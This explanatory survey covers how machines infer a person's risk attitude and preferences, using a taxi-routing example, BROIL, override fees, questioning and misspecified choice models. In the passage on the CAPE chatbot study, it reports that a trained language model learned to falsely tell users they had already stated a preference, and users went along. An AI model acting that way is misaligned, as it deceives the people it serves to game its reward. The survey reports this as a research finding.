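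The first test was deciding when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Doing nothing had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high cost, which grew as the machine aged. The policy optimised for the average rewards never replaced the parts. The policy optimised for the worst 1 per cent of cases always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Policies between these extremes had a slightly lower average value but did much better in the worst cases.

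In the second test, a robot saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator stayed on white, but the demonstration didn't cover one corner, where the shortest way out crossed red. The policy for the average reward function took that shortcut. BROIL's most cautious policy avoided red altogether when BROIL compared the robot's performance with the demonstrator's. When BROIL instead used the value of the policy itself, the policy crossed one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a longer route crosses more of them.

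The researchers compared BROIL with two older methods. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores type risk, is designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of square and otherwise act as randomly as possible. It sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL, a worst-case method, avoided red but was also designed to match the demonstrator's visits, so it often took a long time to leave. BROIL did better than both on average and in the tail. This is unsurprising, because the researchers scored the policies on the same posterior that BROIL optimises, in a grid they had built to show its benefits. The comparison shows how badly the older methods can do with ambiguous demonstrations, but not that real users would prefer BROIL's policies.

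BROIL needed a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their program runs its current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward function and finds σ. It then adjusts the policy to do better on average and under the reward functions in the tail. Scoring under every reward function takes more computing but no extra runs. With few demonstrations, the program outperformed other leading methods of learning from demonstrations.

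*Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) applies conditional value at risk to games in which players are uncertain about one another's types. It describes the risk in Capponi and colleagues' work as outcome risk, although the machine's risk measure in that model also covers type risk. The experimental results are hard to interpret because, for the risk-sensitive algorithms, the reported average of the worst outcomes is higher than the average of all outcomes, which is impossible under the paper's definition.

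Bajgar and colleagues give an example of how caution can change a plan. Their robot knows the reward of every tile in a grid except one, which lies on the short way to the goal. Its prior for that tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the one demonstration it sees does not settle whether the tile is worth crossing. When the robot plans with the posterior mean, it values the short way at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it crosses the tile. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean reward, the value of the short way falls to 2.7 and the robot goes round. Like the penalty for variance in the taxi example, this subtraction penalises an option for possibly being better than expected as well as for possibly being worse.

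They also measured the effect of caution on 100 random grids, using both slow, accurate sampling from the posterior and their own fast approximation. In the table, 0 is the result of acting at random and 100 is the best possible result under the true rewards.

| Posterior and aim of the policy | True rewards | Average over posterior | Worst tenth of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate sampling, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
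| Accurate sampling, worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Fast approximation, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Fast approximation, worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With accurate sampling, caution improved the tail by 2.2 points and lowered the posterior average by 4.4. With the fast approximation, it improved the tail by only 0.7 and lowered the average by 16.8. Both improvements are smaller than the standard errors of the figures. A cautious policy depends most on the tail of the posterior, where a method that approximates the middle well may be less accurate.

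The policy that was truly best for the demonstrator scored only 64.0 on the posterior average and −4.1 in the worst tenth, so a cautious robot would have rejected it. The policy crossed many squares that the demonstrations never covered, and the robot had no evidence that those squares were safe.

### Changing plans without learning anything

Caution about types can also make a machine abandon its plan. Suppose a passenger hates either tunnels or bridges, with equal probability, and would travel up to 10 extra minutes to avoid the one she hates. A detour avoids both but takes 7 minutes longer.

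Suppose a worst-case car has two trips to plan. If it uses the tunnel once and the bridge once, either type loses 10 in total, whereas she would lose 14 with two detours, so it plans to take the tunnel first and the bridge second. After the first trip, the car has learned nothing about her, but it now considers the second trip on its own. She might lose 10 on the bridge and would lose only 7 on the detour, so the car takes the detour. If she hates tunnels, she has now lost 17, more than under either of the plans the car considered at the start. A car using conditional value at risk at 90 per cent would do the same. An averaging car would not, because the tunnel and the bridge each have an average loss of 5 on every trip, which is less than the detour's 7.

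Most planning methods rely on *dynamic programming*, which works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, study which attitudes to uncertainty allow this when a machine knows the rewards but not the probabilities of moving between states. They consider risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and never penalise an improvement. If the unknown probabilities stay fixed, the only such measures that allow dynamic programming in general are the worst case and the best case. Value at risk, conditional value at risk and even the average do not.

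Their example shows why the average fails. A process earns 1 at each step until it stops. It continues with an unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each later reward counts half as much as the one before. The average value is 1.39, but the state-by-state calculation gives 1.35 because it treats X as newly drawn at every step, even though a process that has already lasted several steps probably has a high X.

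Applying these results to types takes some care, because the unknowns in the two-phase problem are the rewards. Averaging works here because the machine's visits to each state do not depend on the person's type. The worst case loses its guarantee because the theorem assumes that the unknowns in different states are independent, whereas one fixed type affects all of them. This is why the worst-case car changes its plan about the bridge. The original two routes avoid this problem for the rules that amount to choosing a θ, because the car can use the same θ throughout.

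One way to keep a cautious machine consistent is to have it commit to its first plan. BROIL's linear programme produces a complete policy from the starting point, but the robot would have to follow that policy without solving the problem again halfway through. Another way is to keep a record of what each type has already lost, which is a form of the larger state description that Benyamine and colleagues suggest. A car with a record of taking the tunnel on the first trip would take the bridge on the second, because the total is then 10 for either type.

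A third way is to apply the risk measure again at every step, as though the unknown were redrawn each time. This makes dynamic programming valid again, and *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses it for unknown transition probabilities. In the tunnel example, the car would take both detours at a total cost of 14. Its plan would be consistent, but it would allow for the passenger hating tunnels on Monday and bridges on Tuesday, even though her type is fixed.

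Wang and Zhou also prove that their method tends to underestimate the value of policies, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the error. This suits a machine that keeps learning, because it becomes less cautious as it learns more. In the two-phase problem, learning stops when the observation period ends, so any excess caution left at that point is permanent.

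### Who gains and who pays

With a 10 per cent chance that the passenger is the cautious type, route A has an expected regret of 1 and route B 1.8. Over a thousand such passengers, a company that chooses B spares a hundred people a loss of 10 each and imposes a loss of 2 on the other nine hundred. Some people will still prefer B, because a large loss to one person can matter more than many small ones. The case for caution is stronger when the large loss is a disaster. Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that detects an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down, but caution matters much less for the vacuum cleaner.

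However, if the scores measure how bad each outcome is, the average already accounts for the size of the loss. That is why averaging leads the car to take B even when the probability of the cautious type is only one in five. A tail rule gives the same loss extra weight, which needs a separate justification, such as fairness to unusual people or doubt about the probabilities.

The extra weight can be out of proportion to what is at stake. Suppose roadworks raise route B's mean to 44. Route B then scores 45 for the tolerant type and 49 for the cautious one, while A still scores 34 and 50. The worst-case car takes B, which is better than A by 1 for a cautious passenger but worse by 11 for a tolerant one. Under minimax regret, the car takes A, the less predictable route. Being careful about a person's type is therefore different from choosing the option with the least outcome risk.

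The worst-case rule also depends on which types are on the list. Suppose route C is open again, with its mean of 41 and variance of 60, and route B's mean is back to 35. If the manufacturer adds a type with θ = 0.2, however improbable, the worst-case car switches from B to C, which makes each trip 5.6 worse for the tolerant passenger. Minimax regret keeps the car on B, but under that rule a route the car never uses can change its choice between the others. Suppose there are only the original two types and routes A and B, and a short cut opens that takes 5 minutes ten times in eleven and 115 minutes otherwise. It scores 25 for the tolerant type and 65 for the cautious one. The largest regrets are now 10 for A, 11 for B and 25 for the short cut, so the car switches from B to A.

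These rules depend even more on the choice of scale than the average does. Adding a constant to all of one type's scores never changes which route has the best average, but it can change which route these rules choose. Suppose the tolerant type also dislikes leaving home, which adds 20 to every trip. Route A now scores 54 for her and route B scores 56, so she is worse off than the cautious type on either route. The worst-case car and the car using conditional value at risk at 90 per cent both switch to A, although neither type's preference between the routes has changed.

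Regret avoids this problem because the constant cancels out, but the unit still matters. Brown and Niekum fix the unit by requiring the sizes of the reward weights to add up to 1. If the car uses Trinh and colleagues' normalised regret instead of regret in minutes, both mistakes have a regret of 2, so A and B tie under the minimax rule.

### Whose attitude to risk should govern?

The passenger's own θ should decide how the car treats unpredictable traffic, at least if the car's job is to defer to her. It can't decide how cautious the car should be about θ itself, because θ is not a gamble for her. Someone else has to choose that level of caution, and a very cautious choice can override her own attitude to traffic risk. The tolerant passenger in a worst-case car gets the routes of a woman with θ = 0.05, however clearly her choices during the observation window showed that she would take risks.

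Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle that we should use a person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that she is as risk-avoidant as a reasonable person could be. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seat belts are broken. She needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would rather have set off on time. For the taxi, the principle gives the same answer as the worst-case rule with unreasonable types excluded.

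The principle is less clear when the car has observed a passenger for a while. Her attitude is then partly known, and a 1 per cent chance that she is cautious seems a weak reason to treat her as cautious. Conditional value at risk offers a compromise, because it lets the car treat her as tolerant once there is enough evidence that she is.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also question whether it is safer to err on the side of caution. A financial planner who is more cautious than his client lowers her chance of a large gain as well as her chance of a loss, and money she never earns is worth as much as money she loses. They reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for hypothetical portfolios between 1970 and 2014. In the conservative portfolio, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000, with a largest loss of 14 per cent. In the aggressive one, it would have grown to about $892,000, with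 a largest loss of 44 per cent. A client who could have tolerated the larger loss would have a serious complaint against an adviser who assumed that she couldn't.

The right attitude may also depend on the machine's role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish *proxy agents*, which represent a user, from *off-the-shelf tools*, which people use to get a result. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in a user's name should take the risks that the user would take. For a tool, the developer can set the attitude, ideally by offering a few versions with published track records. Each version of a travel assistant, for instance, could come with figures for how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports. In intermediate cases, a developer can defer to users but refuse plainly reckless attitudes. In the two-phase problem, this would mean leaving types with those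 attitudes out of the type space.

Developers have their own reasons for caution, such as avoiding lawsuits and damage to their reputation. These reasons may be legitimate, but they are not evidence about what the passenger wants. If a taxi company takes everyone along route B to avoid complaints from a few, it should count the 2 minutes each tolerant passenger loses as time taken from her to protect the company.

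When one policy serves many people, being cautious about their types means deciding how to share losses among them. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know which member of society she will be, maximises her average prospects. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, starts from a similar thought experiment but adds her principle about risk, and concludes that the interests of the worse off deserve more weight. On that view, the company should lean towards route B even if most of its passengers would vote for A.

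Other philosophers have extended the same reasoning to future generations, whose attitudes nobody can observe. They argue that respecting those attitudes requires caution on future people's behalf, which would weaken the case for preventing human extinction because survival also brings serious risks. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, denies that respect for other people's attitudes requires this caution.

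## When the person can teach, correct or answer questions

So far the person has behaved as if nobody were watching during the observation window, and has had no say after it closed. In practice, a passenger who knows that the car is learning from her may choose her routes with that in mind. She may also overrule the car on a later trip, or it may ask her what she wants. All of this gives the machine more information than watching alone, usually at some inconvenience to her.

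### Teaching by example

The usual assumption, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call *demonstration by expert*, is that the person takes the action that is best for her at that moment and ignores its effect on the robot's beliefs. They used their office-supplies game to prove that acting this way can be a mistake. In that game, the person makes two items and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ.

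Suppose the robot expects her to make whatever she values most. If she makes two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes the mixed batch. A person with θ below 0.5 can therefore compare two totals:

two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

The totals are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, a person who leans towards paperclips is indifferent at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Anyone whose θ is between these values should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each. But the robot then makes a batch worth 50 instead of 45.9, which raises her total from 46.92 to 51.

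This works whether or not the robot accounts for her teaching. If it takes into account that she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, the mean of θ after that choice is still 0.5, so the robot still makes the mixed batch. Neither she nor the robot can then do better by changing strategy alone.

The average gain in this game is small because only people near the middle benefit. If θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected total rises from 69 to 69.27. She can also teach too much. If she makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, as in the earlier version of the example, the expected total falls to 68.1. At θ = 0.35, she would get 51 when making two staples would have got her 59.8.

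Knowing that the car is watching can also make a passenger more careful. Suppose the car starts with even odds on the two types, watches one trip and then chooses the route for one more. It will copy whichever route she takes, so if the tolerant passenger takes route B by mistake, she ends up 4 worse off instead of 2. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 0.5, her chance of making that mistake falls from 27 to 12 per cent, and it is close to zero if the car will choose the route for ten later trips. Route B is then much stronger evidence of caution than it would be if passengers considered only the current trip.

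### What a good demonstration contains

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The rewards formed overlapping bumps around known points on a grid, and θ listed the bumps' heights, each between −1 and 1. A simulated person first steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot estimated θ from her path, then navigated alone from a random square.

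The robot's learning method looked for rewards that would explain how much time her path spent near each bump. The simulated teacher took advantage of this. She first worked out how much time the robot would expect a person with her θ to spend near each bump, averaged over all the paths such a person might take. She then chose the single path with the highest score, where

score = reward along the path − η × (squared difference between the path's times and the expected times)

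and η sets how much reward she will sacrifice to communicate. In one example, a person acting only for herself went straight to the highest bump and stayed there, so the robot learned where that bump was and little else. The teacher visited both areas of high reward.

The researchers repeated the comparison for 500 random values of θ, with either 3 or 10 bumps. The robot had lower regret and estimated the rewards more accurately after instructive demonstrations, and the differences were highly significant. The gain in accuracy was larger with 3 bumps, probably because a short path can't convey ten numbers as well as three.

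A second experiment varied λ, a setting in the robot's learning method that works much like β, so the robot learns nothing when λ is 0. When λ is very high, the robot expects only the best path, and because many values of θ share the same best path, the teacher cannot tell the robot which one is hers. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ, where different values of θ lead the robot to expect different mixtures of paths. So a designer may get better results by assuming the teacher is somewhat unreliable, even when she makes no mistakes.

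These experiments used only a simulated teacher, which had an exact model of how the robot learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach in this way, and the people in Trinh and colleagues' later study may have done so.

### Overruling the car

The passenger in the 2017 model, who can override the car for a fixed fee, can keep teaching it after it has started to drive. In Capponi and colleagues' example, routes A and B begin with the same streets, so she has no reason to override the car there. The routes separate at the third step, where the tolerant passenger and the cautious passenger would choose different routes. A single override therefore reveals her type, and she never has to pay the fee again.

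Her doing nothing can reveal just as much. Suppose the car is heading for route B and overriding it is as bad for her as losing 1 minute. The tolerant passenger would override, because route A saves her the equivalent of 2 minutes, so a passenger who lets the car continue must be the cautious one. An override reveals less when there are more types. Suppose θ could be 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2 and the routes are A, B and C. If B and C share the next street, steering away from A rules out only θ = 0.01.

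The option to override should also change the car's first choice of route. On a single trip, a passenger will overrule the car if the fee is lower than what she would lose by staying on its route. The cautious passenger therefore loses the smaller of the fee and 10 if the car starts towards A, and the tolerant passenger loses the smaller of the fee and 2 if it starts towards B.

| Fee for an override | Car should start towards A if the probability of the tolerant type exceeds |
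|---|---|
| 10 or more | 83% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 2 or less | 50% |

When overriding the car takes little effort, the car should act for the most probable type, because the aim is then to minimize how often she has to correct it. If the car remembers the correction, she will accept more inconvenience to make it. The tolerant passenger with ten trips ahead of her would accept an inconvenience of up to 20 to get the car off route B.

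All of this depends on her noticing where the car is going. If she is asleep at the fork, the car will wrongly take her silence as consent.

### Planning for both sides at once

If the passenger and the car each plan around the other, they seem to face Harsanyi's regress of guesses about guesses. Both founding papers avoid this with an imaginary coordinator, who sees everything that the person and the machine both see but does not know θ. The coordinator writes one set of rules for the machine and one for each type of person, and the person follows the set for her type.

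This turns a game into a planning problem with one decision maker. The hidden state combines the current state of the world with the person's type, so 100 street corners and two types give 200 combinations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's posterior, which makes the problem exponentially easier than a general game with hidden information.

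Capponi and colleagues extended the method to risk measures. Their proof that any solution to the coordinator's problem is an equilibrium requires M, the machine's risk measure, to fall whenever any one type's score falls. But the monotonicity axiom guarantees only that M won't rise, so M may stay the same.

The theorem can therefore fail even for a measure that satisfies all three of the paper's axioms, such as the worst case. Suppose M is the higher of the two types' scores and an override adds 1 to a passenger's score. If the car heads for B, the cautious passenger scores 40, which is the best she can get. The tolerant passenger scores 36 if she stays silent and 35 if she overrides, but M is 40 either way. A plan in which the tolerant passenger stays silent therefore solves the coordinator's problem, but it isn't an equilibrium because she would do better to override. Conditional value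 at risk at the 90 per cent level gives the same result if the cautious type has a probability of at least 10 per cent.

A weaker version of the theorem still holds. If we start from any solution, keep the car's rules fixed and let each type switch to her best reply, assuming she has one, no score rises. M therefore can't rise, and the new plan is still a solution. The car can't improve on it, because M is already as low as possible. So at least one solution is an equilibrium, though others may not be.

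An equilibrium can also be a bad arrangement. In the office-supplies game, suppose the robot reads the signals backwards, making 90 staples when it sees two paperclips and 90 paperclips when it sees two staples. A person with θ = 0.1 then gets 81.2 by making two paperclips and only 10.8 by making two staples, so she makes paperclips, which confirms the robot's reading. Under the ordinary convention she would get 82.8. A coordinator would choose the better convention, but nobody can program the person to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how two independent parties would settle on good strategies.

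### What an answer is worth

A question lets the machine learn before it makes a mistake. Suppose the passenger can tell the car her type exactly. The value of her answer per trip is the car's expected regret without it, which depends on what the car has already observed. The table assumes even odds at the start and β = 0.5.

| Routes seen so far | Probability that she is cautious | Value of an answer per later trip | Value over 100 trips |
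|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 100 |
| B | 79% | 0.43 | 43 |
| B, B | 93% | 0.14 | 14 |
| B, B, B | 98% | 0.04 | 4 |
| A | 0.9% | 0.09 | 9 |

If the car has 100 trips left and answering a question is as bad for her as losing 10 minutes, the question is worth asking after one or two Bs, but not after three Bs or an A. Watching her can provide most of the value of asking. On average, three watched trips reduce the expected regret over the next 100 trips from 100 to about 12, so a question after that is worth about 12. Asking has a greater advantage when her trips reveal little, for example because the two routes have nearly the same variance.

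Real answers are less reliable than this. Alsabah and colleagues cite research in which six standard questionnaires gave poorly correlated ratings of the same investor's risk tolerance, and other research in which people tolerated hypothetical risks better than real ones. Their automated adviser therefore asks the investor to choose an actual portfolio. Each month, it either does this or chooses a portfolio itself.

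The study prices each request at 0.08 per cent of her savings. This is the value of an hour of her time, $29.51 based on median household income, divided by an average account of $37,500.

The paper proves an upper limit on how many requests the adviser needs in each market condition before it acts alone:

requests = 1 + 4 × (variance of her errors) ÷ (accepted chance of failure × squared step between possible values of θ)

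In the simulation, her errors of up to 3 had a variance of 3.1, and the possible values of θ were 0.1 apart. For a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives a limit of 24,801 requests, yet the simulated adviser did well with five. The limit is much higher because it covers the hardest cases and assumes the adviser must find θ exactly, which is hardly necessary for choosing a portfolio.

Making more requests lowered the investor's returns at first and raised them later, so the right number depends on how long the adviser will use the answers. For an investor with θ = 5 in the middle market condition, a rough calculation suggests that a second request makes up for the returns lost at first within a year spent in that condition, while a sixth takes about ten years. The adviser in the study makes the same number of requests regardless of the time left, and Alsabah and colleagues acknowledge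 that a less aggressive method may suit short investments better.

The adviser also did better than an investor who chose every portfolio herself, even when the simulation assigned no value to her time. Averaging several of her choices cancelled out much of the error in each. This assumes that her errors average to zero. An investor who always takes too much risk would teach the adviser to do the same.

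### Choosing what to ask

Some uncertainty does no harm, so the robot in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) asks where its mistakes might be most serious, rather than where it is most uncertain. For each possible starting state, it calculates the 95 per cent value at risk of its policy's loss, the same kind of measure that Trinh and colleagues use in their stopping rule. It asks the person what she would do in the state with the highest figure, updates its posterior, and repeats this until the highest figure is low enough.

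In one small grid, every path from the right-hand side crossed a blue square. A method that made its requests where the best action was most uncertain placed the first two next to blue squares. The risk-based method made the same first request but then moved on to a yellow square, because the robot had to cross blue from the right-hand side whatever the person thought of it. On random grids, the risk-based method reduced the robot's losses quickly.

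The researchers also tried a different kind of question, in which the robot shows the person a path and she marks the good and bad stretches. Here an older method that maximised the information from each answer learned more per question than the risk-based method. But it took 866 seconds to choose each question, longer than most people would wait, while the risk-based method took 0.01 seconds.

A machine can also learn more without asking questions, by changing the situations that the person faces. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied a maze in which a person moves a cart towards three rewards and a helper, who doesn't know where they are, decides which doors to unlock. Each set of open doors creates a new maze, so her path gives the helper new evidence about where the rewards are. The helper soon had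 much less regret than a learner that watched her repeatedly in a single maze, whether she acted perfectly or made Boltzmann mistakes, although the researchers averaged over only five and ten runs.

They also proved that if the helper can create any environment, there is one in which the person's best behaviour determines her rewards completely, apart from their zero and unit. The theorem assumes that she never makes a mistake and that the helper sees her full policy. The right environment depends on the rewards the helper is trying to learn, so the helper can't build it directly. But it can build the environment that would confirm a particular guess and find out in one round whether the guess is right.

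A taxi company could apply the same idea by offering a passenger the pair of routes that best separates the possible types.

### Five questions for a new user

If the machine has never observed a person, it may have to ask her a few questions instead. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case for chatbots in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. Chatbot users differ in whether they want, for example, formal definitions, humour or worked examples. Each problem had 20 to 30 such criteria, but a typical user cared about only two to four, so a question chosen at random would usually get the reply that she had no strong preference.

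Their system, CAPE, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. After each answer, it updates its predictions for all the criteria, including those it hasn't asked about. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, it raises its estimate that she wants formal definitions and may ask about those next. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response. A score of 0 means the response suits the user no better than one written without information about her preferences, and 100 means it suits her as well as one based on her full profile.

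| Problems | Average preferences, no questions | Language model trained to ask, five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73 | 71 | 77 |
| Mathematics | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| Social reasoning | 82 | 71 | 87 |
| Common sense | 72 | 55 | 78 |

Most of the benefit came from the prior, which is the system's knowledge of what users want on average. The prior added 72 to 82 points before the system asked anything, and five questions added 4 to 6 more. Answering five questions for that gain makes more sense before months of tutoring than before a quick reply about back pain.

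How CAPE chose its questions made little difference. Its chosen questions closed 24 per cent of the gap between knowing only the population average and knowing the person's preferences fully. Random questions closed 21 per cent, so choosing well saved about one question in six. CAPE's inferences from the answers mattered much more. When the researchers removed the learned links between preferences, results stayed close to those of the population average however many questions the system asked.

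The language model in the table learned to ask questions by trial and error, from a single score at the end of each conversation. It had 8 billion parameters, compared with about 12,000 for CAPE, but did worse than asking nothing on three of the four kinds of problem. On one medical problem, it gave eight users with different preferences the same first three questions. Another version, trained with more talkative simulated users, learned to open its questions by falsely claiming that the user had already mentioned a preference, and the simulated user went along with the claim. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading language models in which 29 per cent of attempts to find out a user's preferences made the response suit her less well than a generic one.

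All the users in these experiments were simulated, with fixed preferences and consistent answers. Real users contradict themselves and change their minds, which would make each answer less informative and might weaken the links between preferences that CAPE relies on.

### Whether to stop asking

A machine that stops learning after a fixed period keeps any errors it still has. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study a machine that chooses repeatedly among several actions without knowing what outcomes they tend to produce or how much the person wants those outcomes. It never sees her reward. It can ask her about an action, but each question carries a penalty of 1 and the answer is noisy. They prove that if the machine only gathers information for a fixed time and then only acts, its total regret grows in proportion to the number of periods,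 because there is always some chance that it settled on the wrong action.

Asking at regular intervals forever also makes regret grow in proportion to time, since the machine keeps incurring a penalty for answers it no longer needs. Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws one possibility at random each time and acts as if it were true, never asks. It takes only actions that might be the best available, and asking is never the best because it carries a penalty of 1.

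*Information-directed sampling* avoids these problems by choosing, in each period, the mixture of actions with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained. The machine asks often while answers are informative and less often as they become less so. Jeon and Van Roy prove that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of periods. In simulations with 16 actions, total regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of periods. The regret of two-phase machines still grew in proportion to the number of periods, even after they had tried every action and question 100 or 500 times.

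The theorem against two-phase machines applies when the first phase has a fixed length. If a designer makes that phase longer for longer jobs, but less than proportionally, the average regret per period can still shrink towards zero. Whether the machine should ask a question also depends on the size of the remaining loss. After three observed trips, the taxi's expected regret over the next 100 is close to the 10 minutes the question takes. Over 10,000 trips it is about 1,200 minutes, so a car that will drive someone that often should ask.

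## When the model of the person is wrong

Most of the calculations so far assume that the passenger's true type is on the car's list and that the choice model describes how she really chooses. Statisticians call the failure of either assumption *misspecification*. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior in that case, but it divides all the probability among the types on the list and leaves none for the possibility that the list is wrong.

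### Becoming certain of the wrong type

Suppose the car allows only θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.05, with β = 0.5, but the passenger's θ is 0.02. Route A scores 38 for her and route B scores 37, where lower is better, so she slightly prefers B and takes it on 62 per cent of trips. If the car starts with even odds on the two types and never observes her, it acts for the mean type, 0.03, and correctly takes B.

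If the car does watch her, each B moves the log-odds by 1.31 towards θ = 0.05, and each A moves them by 4.69 towards θ = 0.01. The average movement per trip is

0.378 × 4.69 − 0.622 × 1.31 = 0.96 nats towards θ = 0.01

After ten trips, the odds are typically about 15,000 to 1 that she is the tolerant type, who prefers A. The car takes A whenever those odds exceed 5 to 1.

| Trips watched | Chance that the car then takes A |
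|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 50 | 99% |

Taking A has a regret of 1 per trip for her, so the car serves her worse on average the longer it watches. This happens because the cautious type on the list almost never takes A, so seeing her take A once outweighs seeing her take B three times.

In general, the posterior settles on the type whose choice probabilities are closest to the person's real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here the divergence is 0.27 nats for θ = 0.01 and 1.23 nats for θ = 0.05. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with first analysing this behaviour in 1966. For a short list of types and repeated independent choices, the result follows from adding the log-odds as above. Infinite type spaces need extra conditions, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show with examples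 in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

The closest type in this sense may not prefer the same route as the passenger. With these two types on its list, the car ends up certain of θ = 0.01 if the passenger takes A on more than about 22 per cent of trips. That includes everyone whose θ is between 1/60 and about 0.025, all of whom prefer B. At about 0.025, the two listed types are equally close to the passenger, and the log-odds rise and fall with no overall trend. After a hundred trips, the car will probably be nearly certain of one of the two types, but which one depends on chance.

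A learner can therefore become certain of opposite conclusions about two passengers who differ only slightly but fall on either side of that point. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that such jumps can happen even when the error in the model is arbitrarily small. In its example, a learner sometimes receives a reward, but her model allows only for penalties. She ends up blaming herself for what happens, however small this error is.

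### Overestimating how reliably she chooses

The car can also choose the wrong route when her true type is on the list. Suppose she has θ = 0.05 but chooses carelessly, with β = 0.1. She then takes A on 27 per cent of trips, which is above the 22 per cent threshold. A car that assumes β = 0.5 slowly becomes certain that she is tolerant and takes her along A, at a regret of 10 per trip.

The opposite error is less harmful here. If her β is 0.5 and the car assumes 0.1, the car still settles on the right type but learns more slowly. The average evidence per trip falls from 3.1 to 0.4 nats for the tolerant passenger and from 1.3 to 0.5 nats for the cautious one.

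A car that allows every value of θ does better with the careless passenger. It looks for the θ that explains how often she takes A, and after many trips its estimate satisfies

5 − 300 × estimated θ = (true β ÷ assumed β) × (5 − 300 × true θ)

For her this gives an estimate of 0.023, which is much too low but still above 1/60, so the car correctly takes B. A wrong value of β can never move the estimate across the tie point as long as β is positive, but it can still mislead the car about a new route. If a new route opens with a mean of 28 and a variance of 300, the car scores it at 35, better than B's 37.3. With her true preferences, the new route scores 43 and B scores 40, so she would prefer B.

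*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which a wrong assumption about the person's reliability, β, does less damage. If the machine infers every reward weight, the wrong β multiplies all the weights by the same number, which leaves the person's preferred options unchanged. The change of scale still matters once the machine averages over types. In the taxi example, by contrast, the weight on average travel time is fixed at 1, so the whole error goes into θ.

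### How much damage a small error does

Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives nearly right preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They study the single best-fitting θ instead of a full posterior and assume that a correct choice model would identify the true θ.

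Their first theorem shows that when a person's options form a continuous range, the inferred θ can be badly wrong even if her real way of choosing is arbitrarily close to the assumed one. The proof gives her a quirk at exactly the actions the machine observed. Suppose, for example, that she picks a point on a line, and that people with extremely low θ are strongly drawn to one tiny stretch of it. The quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. But if the one recorded choice falls in that stretch, it is strong evidence of a low θ, and the machine treats it as an ordinary choice.

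The second theorem rules out such quirks by requiring the logarithm of each choice probability to be a sufficiently curved, hill-shaped function of θ. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between real and assumed choices

where c measures the curvature. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. Roughly, the condition means that an option which becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again later. This sounds mild, but the $60 gamble that Apesteguia and Ballester analysed breaks it, since under Boltzmann choice the probability of taking the gamble first falls and then rises with risk aversion. The theorem also concerns a wrong choice model, so it offers no protection when the true θ is missing from the list.

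Hong and colleagues tested the more hopeful result on small grids, where a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Her moves went astray 30 per cent of the time, but she believed they did so less often. She therefore tried for the distant goal when stopping would have been wiser, and a machine that modelled her as knowing the true rate overestimated how much she valued that goal. When the researchers varied how far her belief was from the truth, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Short-sighted planning gave a similar pattern.

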